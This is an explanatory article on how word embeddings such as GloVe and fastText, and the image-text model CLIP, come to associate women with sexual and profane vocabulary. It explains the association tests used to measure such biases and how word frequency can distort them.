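# Sexualised and offensive associations with women in word embeddings, image-text datasets and CLIP

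## How word embeddings and CLIP learn associations, and how these are measured

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Software computes these vectors from large collections of text, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Programs for translation, auto-complete and screening job applications have used them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, extends the idea to pictures. It gives images and text vectors in one common space, so that a program can compare a photograph with a description. Both kinds of model learn from material collected automatically from the web, where pornography and abuse of women are common.

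Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, found that the words one popular embedding associates with women include groups of sexual and profane terms. They warned that a model such as CLIP might likewise connect innocent text with pornography. Other researchers have looked for such links in image-caption datasets, in CLIP itself, and in image generators that use parts of CLIP. How far the word-embedding result applies to CLIP depends on how each model learns its associations and on what the standard measure of association detects.

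### From counts of neighbouring words to vectors

The 2022 study uses GloVe embeddings, which Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014, and a 2017 version of fastText. Both are static embeddings, meaning each word has the same vector in every sentence. Each vector has 300 numbers. Both sets were trained on text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The GloVe version was trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) from the archive as it stood in 2014 and covers 2.2 million distinct tokens. The fastText version was trained on 600 billion tokens from the archive as of May 2017 and covers 2 million distinct tokens.

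GloVe starts by counting. A program moves through the text and records, for every word, which other words fall within a ten-word window around it. The result is a vast table in which the entry X(i, j) is the number of times words i and j appeared near each other. The program then gives every word a random vector and adjusts the vectors, over many passes, until this holds as nearly as possible for the pairs in the table:

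w(i) · w(j) + b(i) + b(j) ≈ log X(i, j)

The dot on the left is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The two b terms are single numbers that account for how common each word is overall. Two words therefore need a larger dot product if they occur together more often than their overall frequencies would suggest.

Three hundred numbers cannot exactly reproduce a row with up to 2.2 million entries, so the program must compress each row. Words with similar rows get similar vectors, even if they never occur side by side. fastText, a variant of the earlier method word2vec, gets much the same result without building the table. It adjusts the vectors so that a word and its neighbours predict one another. It can also build a word's vector partly from fragments of the word's spelling.

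Because of this compression, an embedding captures more than how often pairs of words occur together. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it surprises them. A count of word pairs would therefore associate "nurse" with men. In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", because its vector reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

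The same mechanism can place a word with a non-sexual meaning near sexual vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawl contains "webcam" 1,000 times, 400 of them on pages that sell computer equipment and 600 on pornographic pages. GloVe adds the counts from both into one row for "webcam", without recording which kind of page each count came from. The word's single vector therefore reflects its co-occurrence with both "laptop" and sexual vocabulary, and the larger the pornographic share, the nearer it moves to the sexual vocabulary. If the pornographic pages also describe women much more than men, "webcam" moves towards "girl" and "her" as well, because all three appear near many of the same words.

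This is how Caliskan and colleagues explain why "webcam", "pics", "movies" and "Mom" turned up among the sexual terms in their results. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from how the method works. They did not have GloVe's original corpus, and they concede that they could not separate a word's different senses without it. Tracing an embedding's bias to particular training texts is possible in principle, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing so.

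### Cosine similarity and the first bias tests

To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

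The distance between two words is little evidence of bias on its own. "Nurse" lies near "woman" but also fairly near "man", since all three words concern people. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked at the difference between the two distances. They took a word2vec embedding of Google News articles and ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female extreme, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male one. When simple arithmetic on the vectors was used to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the result was "homemaker". Although the corpus was professional journalism, one of the analogies from the embedding matched "he" and "coward" with "she" and a sexual slur.

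*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which later studies adopted. WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts, but it uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time. Using WEAT on GloVe embeddings, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reproduced every human bias they tried. Some were harmless, such as the association of flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness. Others concerned gender. Male names were more strongly associated with career words, and female names with family words. They also scored 50 occupations by their association with women, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each job, taken from American labour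 statistics. An association in an embedding can therefore reflect a fact about the world, a prejudice, or some of each, and WEAT does not distinguish them.

### What the effect size measures

For the question of sexual words, the relevant version is the one that scores a single word at a time. Later papers call it the Single-Category WEAT, or SC-WEAT. It takes a word w and two equally large sets of attribute words, here A for women and B for men:

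d = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

A positive d means that the word is more strongly associated with the female set, and a negative d means that it is more strongly associated with the male set. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Caliskan and colleagues used eight words in each set. The female words were female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter and sister, and the male words were male, he, him, his, man, boy, son and brother.

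Two words a side are enough to see how the formula behaves. The cosines below are invented.

| | Cosines to two female words | Cosines to two male words | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.30, 0.34 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 1.67 |
| Second word | 0.251, 0.252 | 0.249, 0.248 | 0.003 | 0.0018 | 1.64 |

The first word's average similarity is 0.32 to the female words and 0.18 to the male words. Dividing the gap of 0.14 by a sample standard deviation of 0.084 gives a d of about 1.67. The second word is almost equally close to both sets. Its gap is about 47 times smaller, but its d is nearly the same because the spread is smaller by a similar factor. So d measures how consistently the female words score higher than the male words. A "large effect" does not mean that the target word is close to either set, or that the gap between them is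 large.

The denominator of d is the standard deviation across both sets together, so it grows as the sets move apart and limits how large d can get. With eight words in each set, the maximum is about 1.94, however extreme the target word. Cohen's original measure divides by the spread within the groups and has no such limit. The two versions give nearly the same values up to about 0.8 and diverge above that.

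A single attribute word can also produce a medium effect size. If fifteen of the sixteen cosines are identical and only "girl" is closer to the target, d is exactly 0.5, no matter how much closer "girl" is. This is a realistic worry, since "girl" was itself among the sexual terms in the 2022 results. An effect size therefore deserves little trust here without its p-value, which is the share of random reshufflings of the sixteen words into two sets of eight that would give a difference at least as large. In the example, half of all reshufflings leave "girl" in the first set, so p is 0.5 and the result would count as noise.

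The full WEAT compares two sets of targets, X and Y, for instance female and male names. It first computes for each target the plain gap from the top of the SC-WEAT formula, written s(w, A, B), and then compares the two groups:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

The spread is now measured across the targets instead of the attribute words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan caution against comparing these values with those from psychology, because the "subjects" are words, not people. Their test of names with career and family words gave a d of 1.81 and the corresponding human experiment gave 0.72, but this does not mean that GloVe is two and a half times as biased as the people who took the test.

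### How CLIP learns from images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, mostly words and names from Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The cap partly evens out the topics, so their frequencies in CLIP's data may not match those on the web, but it does not change what sort of picture typically accompanies a given word.

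CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. A final multiplication in each encoder maps its output into a shared space, where every vector has length 1. Before training, these vectors are meaningless. Radford and colleagues first trained the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They switched to the easier task of identifying which caption belongs to which image.

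Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The program encodes all the images and all the captions in a batch and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which makes just over a billion combinations. Only 32,768 of them are true pairs. For each image i, the program converts the similarities into a probability that the model would choose the right caption:

p(i) = exp(k · cos(image i, caption i)) / sum over all captions j of exp(k · cos(image i, caption j))

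Here k is a scaling factor learned during training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The error for that image is −log p(i), which is near zero when the model gives the correct caption a probability near 1. The program does the same for each caption against all the images, and averages the two errors. It then adjusts both encoders to reduce this average, which pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of false pairs apart. Radford and colleagues repeated this over the whole dataset 32 times.

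CLIP could learn a sexual association at this step. If pornographic pictures on the web often have captions containing the word "girl", moving the embeddings of captions with "girl" closer to those of such pictures reduces the training error. This happens even though the word is usually innocent, because training only optimises how well the model matches the pairs it is given.

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories that nobody defined in advance. A user writes a candidate caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. With k at 100, if one of two candidate captions leads the other by only 0.05 in cosine similarity, it receives a probability of more than 99 per cent.

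### The association test for images

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) adapted the WEAT to CLIP in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*. This more general form of the test is called the Embedding Association Test (EAT). It uses the same formula, but X and Y are sets of images and A and B are sets of captions. The wording around a phrase changes the vector that CLIP computes, so they put each phrase into five templates, such as "a photo of a ...", which gave them 30 captions each for A and B.

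Wolfe and colleagues argue that the test has a more direct meaning in CLIP than in a word embedding. CLIP matches images to captions by cosine similarity, so they argue that the effect size also indicates how likely a bias is to affect the model's output. They are right about how CLIP matches images to captions, but judging the effect on output requires the raw differences in similarity as well as d. Suppose the two invented gaps from the table above, which had nearly equal values of d, were leads of one caption over another for the same image. With k at 100, the lead of 0.14 would make CLIP almost certain to choose the leading caption, while the lead of 0.003 would give that caption a probability of only 57%.

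The EAT can also mislead because it measures only how much more one group leans towards the A captions than the other does. Suppose that images of women are on average closer to the A captions than to the B captions by 0.05, and images of men by 0.03. Both groups lean towards A, but if the images within each group vary little, d will still be large and positive. A reader could then wrongly conclude that women are linked with A and men with B.

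### What GloVe and CLIP have in common

Caliskan and colleagues base their warning about CLIP on a similarity between how it and GloVe are trained. GloVe sets the similarity of word vectors according to which words appear within a ten-word window of each other, and CLIP sets the similarity of image and text vectors according to which images and captions appear together. Both methods derive meaning only from this co-occurrence. If women and sexual content repeatedly appear together on the web, both should therefore learn to associate them.

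CLIP contains no GloVe vectors, and Radford and colleagues trained its text encoder without weights from any earlier language model. A bias in GloVe therefore cannot have been copied into CLIP. If CLIP shows a similar bias, the likely reason is that both were trained on similar web material. Checking this requires examining the training data, but OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. This is one reason researchers turned to a public substitute, LAION-400M.

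GloVe and CLIP also assign vectors to different units of text. GloVe has one vector for "webcam", which blends all the word's uses. CLIP compares only whole captions with images, and its text encoder processes each word using the words before it. "A webcam on an office desk" and a caption from a pornographic site can therefore get quite different vectors, even if both contain "webcam". This means CLIP can separate the word's innocent sense from its sexual one, which GloVe cannot do. Context helps least with very short prompts, which contain little of it.

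CLIP's text encoder may not capture the meaning of words well enough to pick up such connotations, because its training does not directly optimise word vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) examined this in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* by comparing the encoder with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word of a text. The two are convenient to compare because CLIP's text encoder is a smaller version of the GPT-2 design, with 63 million adjustable numbers against 124 million in the GPT-2 model they used.

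Wolfe and Caliskan found that word vectors point in much more varied directions in CLIP than in GPT-2. They took 10,000 words, each in the context of a sentence, and computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs. The average was 0.96 in the top layer of GPT-2, where almost any two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and 0.24 in CLIP. The five largest numbers in a GPT-2 vector made up more than 97 per cent of its length, compared with 39 per cent in CLIP. A cosine similarity therefore has to be interpreted relative to the model that produced it. A value of 0.9 would be a close match in CLIP but below average in the top layer of GPT-2.

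CLIP's vectors also agreed better than GPT-2's with human judgements of meaning. CLIP's best layer correlated at 0.88 with 51 people's similarity ratings of 65 noun pairs, compared with 0.44 for GPT-2's best layer. On sentence pairs, CLIP scored 0.73 and GPT-2 at most 0.45. Another test uses the SC-WEAT to check whether a model's vectors reflect how pleasant people find each word. CLIP scored 0.88, matching the best earlier result, from GloVe. That score came from single-word vectors in an inner layer, which CLIP never compares directly with images. The vector for the whole text, which CLIP uses for that comparison, still scored 0.80 in the top layer.

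CLIP's text encoder captures the connotations of words about as well as GloVe does, at least for pleasantness. Wolfe and Caliskan did not test sexual connotations, and they could not tell which feature of CLIP's training was responsible for the result. CLIP was trained to distinguish correct pairs of images and captions from incorrect ones, while GPT-2 was trained on running prose, without images or a matching task. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest a comparison with models trained to match pairs of texts, without images. If those models had equally good word vectors, the matching task would be enough to explain the result, and images might add little to what CLIP's text encoder learns about a word.

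## The sexual and profane word clusters in GloVe

Early bias tests started from a known stereotype, such as the association of women with family, and checked whether an embedding contained it. Caliskan and colleagues instead collected the common words most consistently associated with women or with men, used a clustering algorithm to group them by similarity, and then identified each group's theme. This approach can reveal themes that nobody thought to test for, and one of the themes it found among the words associated with women was pornography.

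### Selecting and grouping the words

GloVe's vocabulary file lists tokens in order of frequency. Caliskan and colleagues used the eight female and eight male words of the SC-WEAT to select the 1,000 most frequent tokens with a d of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. A second list holds the 1,000 most frequent tokens with a d of −0.5 or lower and the same p-value limit. The vocabulary is case-sensitive, so "Girl" and "girl" are different tokens with different vectors, and both can appear on the same list.

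The p-value is the stricter of the two conditions. With only eight words for each gender, random reshuffling gives a d of 0.5 or more about one time in six, so a word generally needs a d of about 0.8 to pass. The words that pass lean quite reliably towards one gender.

However, the women's list includes less frequent words than the men's. Among the 10,000 most frequent tokens, 1,187 have a large effect size for men and only 611 for women, so the men's list was complete at a higher frequency cutoff. Sexual slang is seldom among the most common words of a language, so part of the contrast between the lists could come from this difference in cutoff, a possibility that Caliskan and colleagues do not examine. The lists also cannot show how the embedding treats non-binary people, because each token is scored only on a scale between male and female words. Caliskan and colleagues left that to later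 work because data on smaller groups are limited.

They grouped the words with K-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, k, placed among the vectors. It assigns each word to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. It uses only the word vectors, not gender scores or dictionary meanings, so a cluster is a set of words that appear in similar contexts in GloVe's training text.

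Adding more clusters always makes them tighter, so tightness alone cannot determine the number of clusters, k. Caliskan and colleagues used the elbow method, running the program with different values of k and stopping where further clusters brought little improvement. This gave 11 clusters for each list. They also read the clusters at several values of k, judged that each cluster concerned a single concept when k was 11, and wrote the labels themselves.

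### What the clusters contain

The table lists both sets alphabetically, so the two clusters in each row have no special connection. The examples for the two sexual clusters are ordinary words.

| Women's clusters | Examples | Men's clusters | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Words | FREE, CLICK, LOVE | Adventure and Music | Guitar, Champion, Band |
| Beauty and Appearance | attractive, makeup, perfume | Big Tech | Google, API, Cloud |
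| Celebrities and Modeling | magazines, photograph, websites | Engineering and Automotive | BMW, Hardware, Power |
| Cooking and Kitchen | recipes, cinnamon, teaspoon | Engineering and Electronics | circuit, physics, software |
| Fashion and Lifestyle | Shoes, Earrings, Wedding | God and Religion | Bible, creator, praise |
| Female Names | Alice, Julia, Olivia | Male Names | Adam, Michael, CEO |
| Health and Relationships | diabetes, marriage, parenting | Non-English Tokens | del, que, un |
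| Luxury and Lifestyle | balcony, cruise, salon | Numbers, Dates, and Metrics | 1500, acres, £ |
| Obscene Adult Material | girl, teen, webcam | Sports | basketball, coach, victory |
| Sexual Profanities | Girls, Mom, Movies | Sports and Cities | Baseball, Cleveland, ESPN |
| Web Article Titles | Diet, Therapy, Yoga | War and Violence | battle, soldier, terror |

Two of the eleven women's clusters are sexual, while none of the men's clusters is. The men's clusters do include unflattering words, such as "idiot" under Sports, "evil" under God and Religion, and "terrorist" under War and Violence.

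The paper's appendix lists every word. Obscene Adult Material contains 67 and Sexual Profanities 40, together 107 of the 1,000, or 10.7 per cent. Cooking and Kitchen, the more familiar stereotype, has 53. Of the 40 words in Sexual Profanities, 26 also appear in lower case in Obscene Adult Material, so the 107 tokens represent 81 different words. The percentage also counts each token once, however often people use it, so it does not measure how much web text about women is sexual.

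Some of the labels fit badly. Celebrities and Modeling includes "coupon", "membrane" and "triangle", and Web Article Titles includes "Denmark" and "Runtime". K-means assigns every word to a cluster, so words that fit nowhere else end up together in a loose group. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, measured how far readers agree with clusters of this kind. They showed people four words from one cluster and a fifth drawn at random, and asked which was the intruder. People found it 53 per cent of the time in one collection of text and 49 per cent in the other, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Caliskan and colleagues report no such check. It probably matters least for their sexual clusters, because so many of the words are explicit that almost any reader would choose a similar label.

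### Why ordinary words fall among sexual ones

By a rough count, more than half of the 107 tokens have an everyday, non-sexual meaning, including "girl", "teen", "movies", "pics", "webcam", "Mom" and "Wife". Caliskan and colleagues attribute their presence in the cluster to the contexts in which they occur, such as pornographic pages.

The full lists allow a partial check of this explanation, because several pairs of words with nearly the same meaning are in different clusters. "Pics" is in a sexual cluster, while "photos" is in Celebrities and Modeling. "Breasts" is in a sexual cluster, while "breast" is in Health and Relationships with "cancer". "Girl" and "girls" are in a sexual cluster, while "woman" and "women" are in Health and Relationships. Differences in where people use the words can explain these splits, but dictionary meaning cannot. The last example also narrows the finding,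 because it shows that GloVe groups the plain word "woman" with words about health and family.

*Flattening Fantasies* (Chandio, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of how such words are used in pornography. It analysed the titles of 5.4 million videos on xHamster, one of the most visited pornographic sites, where "teen" and "mom" recur as labels. Chandio and colleagues also trained embeddings on the titles and compared words with a masculine and a feminine average. In videos without a nationality tag, the words that leaned feminine mostly described looks, while those that leaned masculine often named manual or technical jobs, such as plumber. A page of such titles would therefore give "mom" or "teen" both sexual and female neighbours. The link to GloVe is indirect, because Chandio and colleagues collected the titles from a single site in 2024, ten years after GloVe's text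 ends.

The same study helps explain the presence of "Asian", the one ethnic term that Caliskan and colleagues single out. They treat it as a sign of intersectional bias, a bias that affects women of a particular group and not only women in general. On xHamster, about a third of the videos carry a nationality tag, and Japanese is the third most common after American and German. Chandio and colleagues also found titles that present Asian women as both submissive and highly sexual. Ethnicity is a selling point on such a site, so "Asian" would often appear near sexual words. This plausibly explains the GloVe result, but a single word is weak evidence for a claim about how the embedding represents Asian women.

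The sexual words split into two clusters by capitalisation. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that capitalised words come mainly from titles and headers, and lower-case words from the body of web pages. Words in a title appear mostly near other capitalised words, which brings the embeddings of capitalised words closer together. Most of the other clusters also divide by case, although the Cooking and Kitchen cluster contains both "bake" and "Bake".

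The effect is clearest with "Mom". The lower-case "mom" and "moms" are in the Health and Relationships cluster, near "pregnancy" and "parenting". The capitalised "Mom" and "Moms" are in the cluster of sexual profanities. Pornographic titles are a likely cause, but the clustering exaggerates the difference. "Mom" was likely to join a capitalised cluster, and none of those is about family life. "Mommy", "Mama" and "Sister" are in Female Names. The result shows only that "Mom" was nearer to the centre of the capitalised sexual cluster than to the other ten centres.

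The clusters show that, in a large sample of the web, pornographic usage was common enough to dominate the vectors of some everyday words for women. Caliskan and colleagues go further, writing that male desires and preferences are creating the identity of girls and women in language. The vectors cannot support that claim, because they record which words appear near which others and contain no information about who wrote the text, who read it or how it affected them.

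### Other methods and other collections of text

The cluster results cover GloVe only. For fastText, Caliskan and colleagues report how many words lean female or male, their parts of speech and their pleasantness ratings, but no clusters. This leaves open whether the sexual clusters come from GloVe's method, its training text or the choice of gender words. The gender words are a concern because one of them, "girl", is in a sexual cluster, although closeness to "girl" alone would not be enough for a word to meet the p-value limit.

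In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) started from American first names instead of gender words. They used K-means to sort the names into 12 groups and the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories. Within each category, the program picked the three words most strongly associated with each group of names. To find out which associations exceeded chance, they randomly rotated the word vectors against the name vectors 10,000 times and counted how often an equally strong association appeared. They looked up the sex, age and ethnicity of people with those names only at the end.

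Swinger and colleagues then asked American crowd workers which links matched stereotypes in society and how offensive those links were. In GloVe, the links rated most offensive included "pornstar", "hottie" and "nubile", which were associated with a group of 525 names. People with those names are 89 per cent female and 85 per cent White, with an average birth year of 1987. In fastText, "maid", "busty" and a slur that the researchers censored were associated with a group of names whose bearers are 93 per cent female and 64 per cent Hispanic. The sexual association therefore does not depend on the word "girl" and is not confined to GloVe.

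The association is also not equally strong for all female names. In GloVe, two older groups of names were 98 and 99 per cent female, with average birth years in the early 1970s, and neither is among the three groups that Swinger and colleagues list as having the most offensive links. The list is short, so this is only weak evidence that the sexual words are linked to younger women's names. Crowd workers also agreed with the program less often for GloVe than for the other embeddings. They matched words to the expected group of names 48 per cent of the time for GloVe and 80 per cent for fastText, choosing from about eight groups on average.

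More general gender bias does not depend on the training method either. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) compared GloVe, fastText and two versions of word2vec, all with a ten-word window, and found gender bias in each using three different measures. The study did not look at sexual content, but its results make it unlikely that a flaw specific to GloVe's algorithm explains the sexual and profane clusters.

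*Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, by Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), found that the choice of text matters much more. Their method is close to that of Caliskan and colleagues. They ranked words by how much nearer they are to an average female vector than to a male one, and grouped the top words with K-means. But they labelled the clusters using a program that assigns words to fixed semantic categories, which leaves less to judgement. They then ranked the labels by how many clusters had them.

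One embedding was trained on 2.8 million comments from r/TheRedPill, a Reddit forum on "sexual strategy" for men that belongs to a loose network of misogynist communities. The most common labels for women were anatomy, intimate or sexual relationships, and judgement of appearance. For men, the same labels ranked 25th, 30th and 40th. The top label for men was power, which ranked 61st for women. A second embedding, trained on 1.4 million comments from r/dating_advice, did not show this pattern, and judgement of appearance ranked higher for men than for women. Both forums are about dating, so a sexual cluster for women depends on how people in a forum write about women, not only on the subject.

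News text gives a milder result. In the Google News embedding, Ferrer and colleagues found that clothing ranked 3rd for women and 20th for men, anatomy 5th and 11th, and judgement of appearance 9th and 29th. None of the differences they highlight involves a sexual label. In celebrity magazine articles, Chang and McKeown likewise found a clothing cluster whose 25 words were all associated with women. In student reviews of computer science professors, the words for women concerned communication and those for men concerned knowledge. None of the sample clusters they discuss is sexual, although students used adjectives such as "hot" and "beautiful" more for female professors.

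Words about appearance are thus associated with women in quite different kinds of text. Openly sexual words are associated with women in two kinds, the unfiltered web and a forum hostile to women. This fits the view that GloVe learned the sexual associations from pornographic pages rather than from a pattern present in all English writing.

A newer set of GloVe vectors would allow a direct repeat of the cluster analysis. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained one set on 220 billion tokens, about two thirds of them from web pages and most of the rest from Reddit. They tested vocabulary, analogies, word similarity and the recognition of names, but not bias. They also converted the text to lower case, so "Mom" and "mom" share one vector. The split between the two sexual clusters therefore could not recur, but a repeat would show which sense dominates the merged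 vector. Carlson and colleagues note that nobody had carefully documented the exact data behind the 2014 vectors. They documented the source of the new ones, which would make it easier to trace a sexual association back to particular pages.

All these embeddings come from English text, but the titles that Chandio and colleagues studied suggest that text that could produce similar associations exists in other languages. They found derogatory sexual terms for women in Arabic and Spanish titles, and sexualised words for a mother-in-law in Indonesian and a sister-in-law in Hindi. Whether those words have become sexual in embeddings of the general web in each language would depend on how much of that web is pornographic.

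### Pleasant but not dominant

Caliskan and colleagues also report that words that lean towards women are, on average, slightly more pleasant than words that lean towards men, which seems to contradict the clusters. The ratings come from a lexicon of about 20,000 English words, almost all of which occur in both embeddings. Crowd workers scored the words for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how active) and dominance (how much control it conveys). The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the female effect size. A positive number means that words with higher ratings lean towards women.

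| | GloVe, all rated words | GloVe, large effects only | fastText, all rated words | fastText, large effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Activity | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

In ordinary English, pleasant words also tend to convey control, or dominance (the two ratings have a correlation of 0.49). Words for women break this pattern because they are slightly more pleasant but slightly less dominant. Caliskan and colleagues connect the pleasantness to the "women are wonderful" effect, the finding in social psychology that people tend to view women more favourably than men.

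The correlations are weak. Even among words with large effects in GloVe, the correlation of 0.17 for pleasantness accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in rank. More importantly, the correlations are calculated over thousands of words, so a small group hardly affects them. The sexual clusters contain 81 different words, which would make up 0.4 per cent of the lexicon even if it included them all.

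An average can also hide a much larger group. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, that 900 of the 1,000 words associated with women average 0.65 for pleasantness, and the other 100, all sexual insults, average 0.30. The overall average is 0.615. If the words associated with men average 0.55 because many of them concern war and crime, the women's words have the higher average even though a tenth of them are abusive. The real lists are somewhat similar. The women's list has many words about weddings, desserts and jewellery, and the men's list includes a cluster about violence.

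Sexual words need not be unpleasant either. "Sexy", "cute", "kissing" and "babe" are all in the two sexual clusters, and a person who rates them one at a time, out of context, may well find them agreeable. In the Reddit study, Ferrer and colleagues scored the words under each label from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. In r/TheRedPill, judgement of appearance scored 0.475, the highest score they report for that forum, and the label applied mainly to women. Anatomy scored −0.120 and sexual relationships −0.035. A measure of average sentiment would have reflected the compliments but not shown that the forum was discussing women chiefly as bodies.

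The dominance ratings fit the sexual clusters better, since treating people as objects means giving them little control. But this correlation also covers the whole lexicon, and it is far weaker in fastText than in GloVe.

The advantage in pleasantness also depends on the text and on what researchers measure. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared first names with lists of positive and negative emotion words, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire. Male names were slightly more positive in a small set of names, but there was no clear difference in a much larger set. Names are a narrower test than a 20,000-word lexicon, so this does not refute Caliskan and colleagues' result, but it suggests that the advantage may not appear in every embedding.

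### The warning about CLIP

In their discussion, Caliskan and colleagues write that "visual semantic systems" such as CLIP "may associate non-sexual text input with pornography" and may also produce degrading sexualised representations of women.

The study does not test this conjecture, since it includes no images and no measurements of CLIP. Caliskan and colleagues base it on the resemblance between the two training methods and cite a 2021 audit of an image-text dataset in support.

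Comparisons between forums and news articles call for some caution because the sexual vocabulary appeared in some collections of English text and not in others. The GloVe clusters also cannot show which pictures accompany words such as "girl" and "mom" in CLIP's training data. CLIP converts its captions to lower case, so "Mom" in a pornographic title and "mom" in a family caption become the same word, and only the rest of the caption can distinguish the two senses.

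## Whether word frequency distorts the embedding result

Caliskan and colleagues also report that common English words tend to be associated more with men than with women. In GloVe, this is true of 93 of the 100 most frequent words, 774 of the top 1,000, 65 per cent of the top 10,000 and 55 per cent of the top 100,000. They interpret this as a "masculine default" in the English of the internet.

A word's gender score may depend partly on how often the word occurs, regardless of the words around it. If so, some of the male lean of common words is an artefact of the method, and the female lean of less common words, including obscene ones, could be too.

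### Gender scores in shuffled text

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested this on text with no real associations between words. They randomly shuffled all the words in the April 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, so that each word occurred as often as before but had random neighbours. They made five shuffled versions, trained embeddings on each and averaged the five gender scores for every word. The score was the numerator of the SC-WEAT formula, with the same sixteen gender words. They sorted the 222,144 words that occur at least 100 times into frequency bands, and divided the average score in each band by the spread of scores within it.

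In shuffled text, a sound measure should give scores of about zero in every frequency band. With GloVe, however, words that occur more than about 10,000 times had male scores with large effect sizes, and rare words had female scores on average. With word2vec, common words also had male scores, but rare words had slightly male scores too. Unshuffled Wikipedia text gave a similar pattern. So did pretrained GloVe vectors based on Wikipedia and newswire, in which roughly the 3,200 most frequent words scored as male and the rest scored as female on average.

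The shuffling proves that the distortion exists but shows less about how large it is, because shuffling also removes most of the other variation between words. A small but consistent shift can then produce a large effect size.

The likely cause is that embeddings record frequency as well as meaning, so common words tend to have similar vectors. Most of the male gender words are more common than their female counterparts. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. The rarest female word, "hers", occurs 5,706 times, and the rarest male word, "boy", 124,326 times. Common words therefore end up nearer the male set, and in GloVe rare words end up nearer the female set.

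Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of "he" directly in a companion experiment, reported in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 1 million, then 100,000, then 10,000. The count of "she" barely changed. Because the deletions were random, "he" still appeared in the same mix of contexts. The researchers then scored 4,384 words by their closeness to "she" minus their closeness to "he".

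In GloVe, common words moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, and rare words moved towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". In fastText, all the words eventually scored as female. The link between frequency and similarity also appeared in all 78 training configurations tested on shuffled text.

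These results also weaken Caliskan and colleagues' comparison of GloVe and fastText. The male lean is smaller in fastText, where 651 of the 1,000 most frequent words have a male score. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the representation of women online improved between the 2014 and 2017 crawls. But frequency affects the two embeddings differently, so the difference could come from the training methods alone.

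### Pointwise mutual information

Gender associations can also be measured without vectors, by counting which words occur together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word x occurs near any word from a set Y with how often it would do so by chance:

PMI(x, Y) = log [P(x, Y) / (P(x) × P(Y))]

P(x, Y) is the probability of finding the two together within a window of text, here ten words. With the female words as set A and the male words as set B, the gender bias of x is the difference between two such values:

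PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

The overall frequency of x, P(x), appears in both terms and cancels out, leaving the ratio of x's probability near the female words to its probability near the male ones. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, obtained a bias of 1.316 for "nurse" in Wikipedia. Since e to the power of 1.316 is about 3.7, "nurse" is about 3.7 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male ones.

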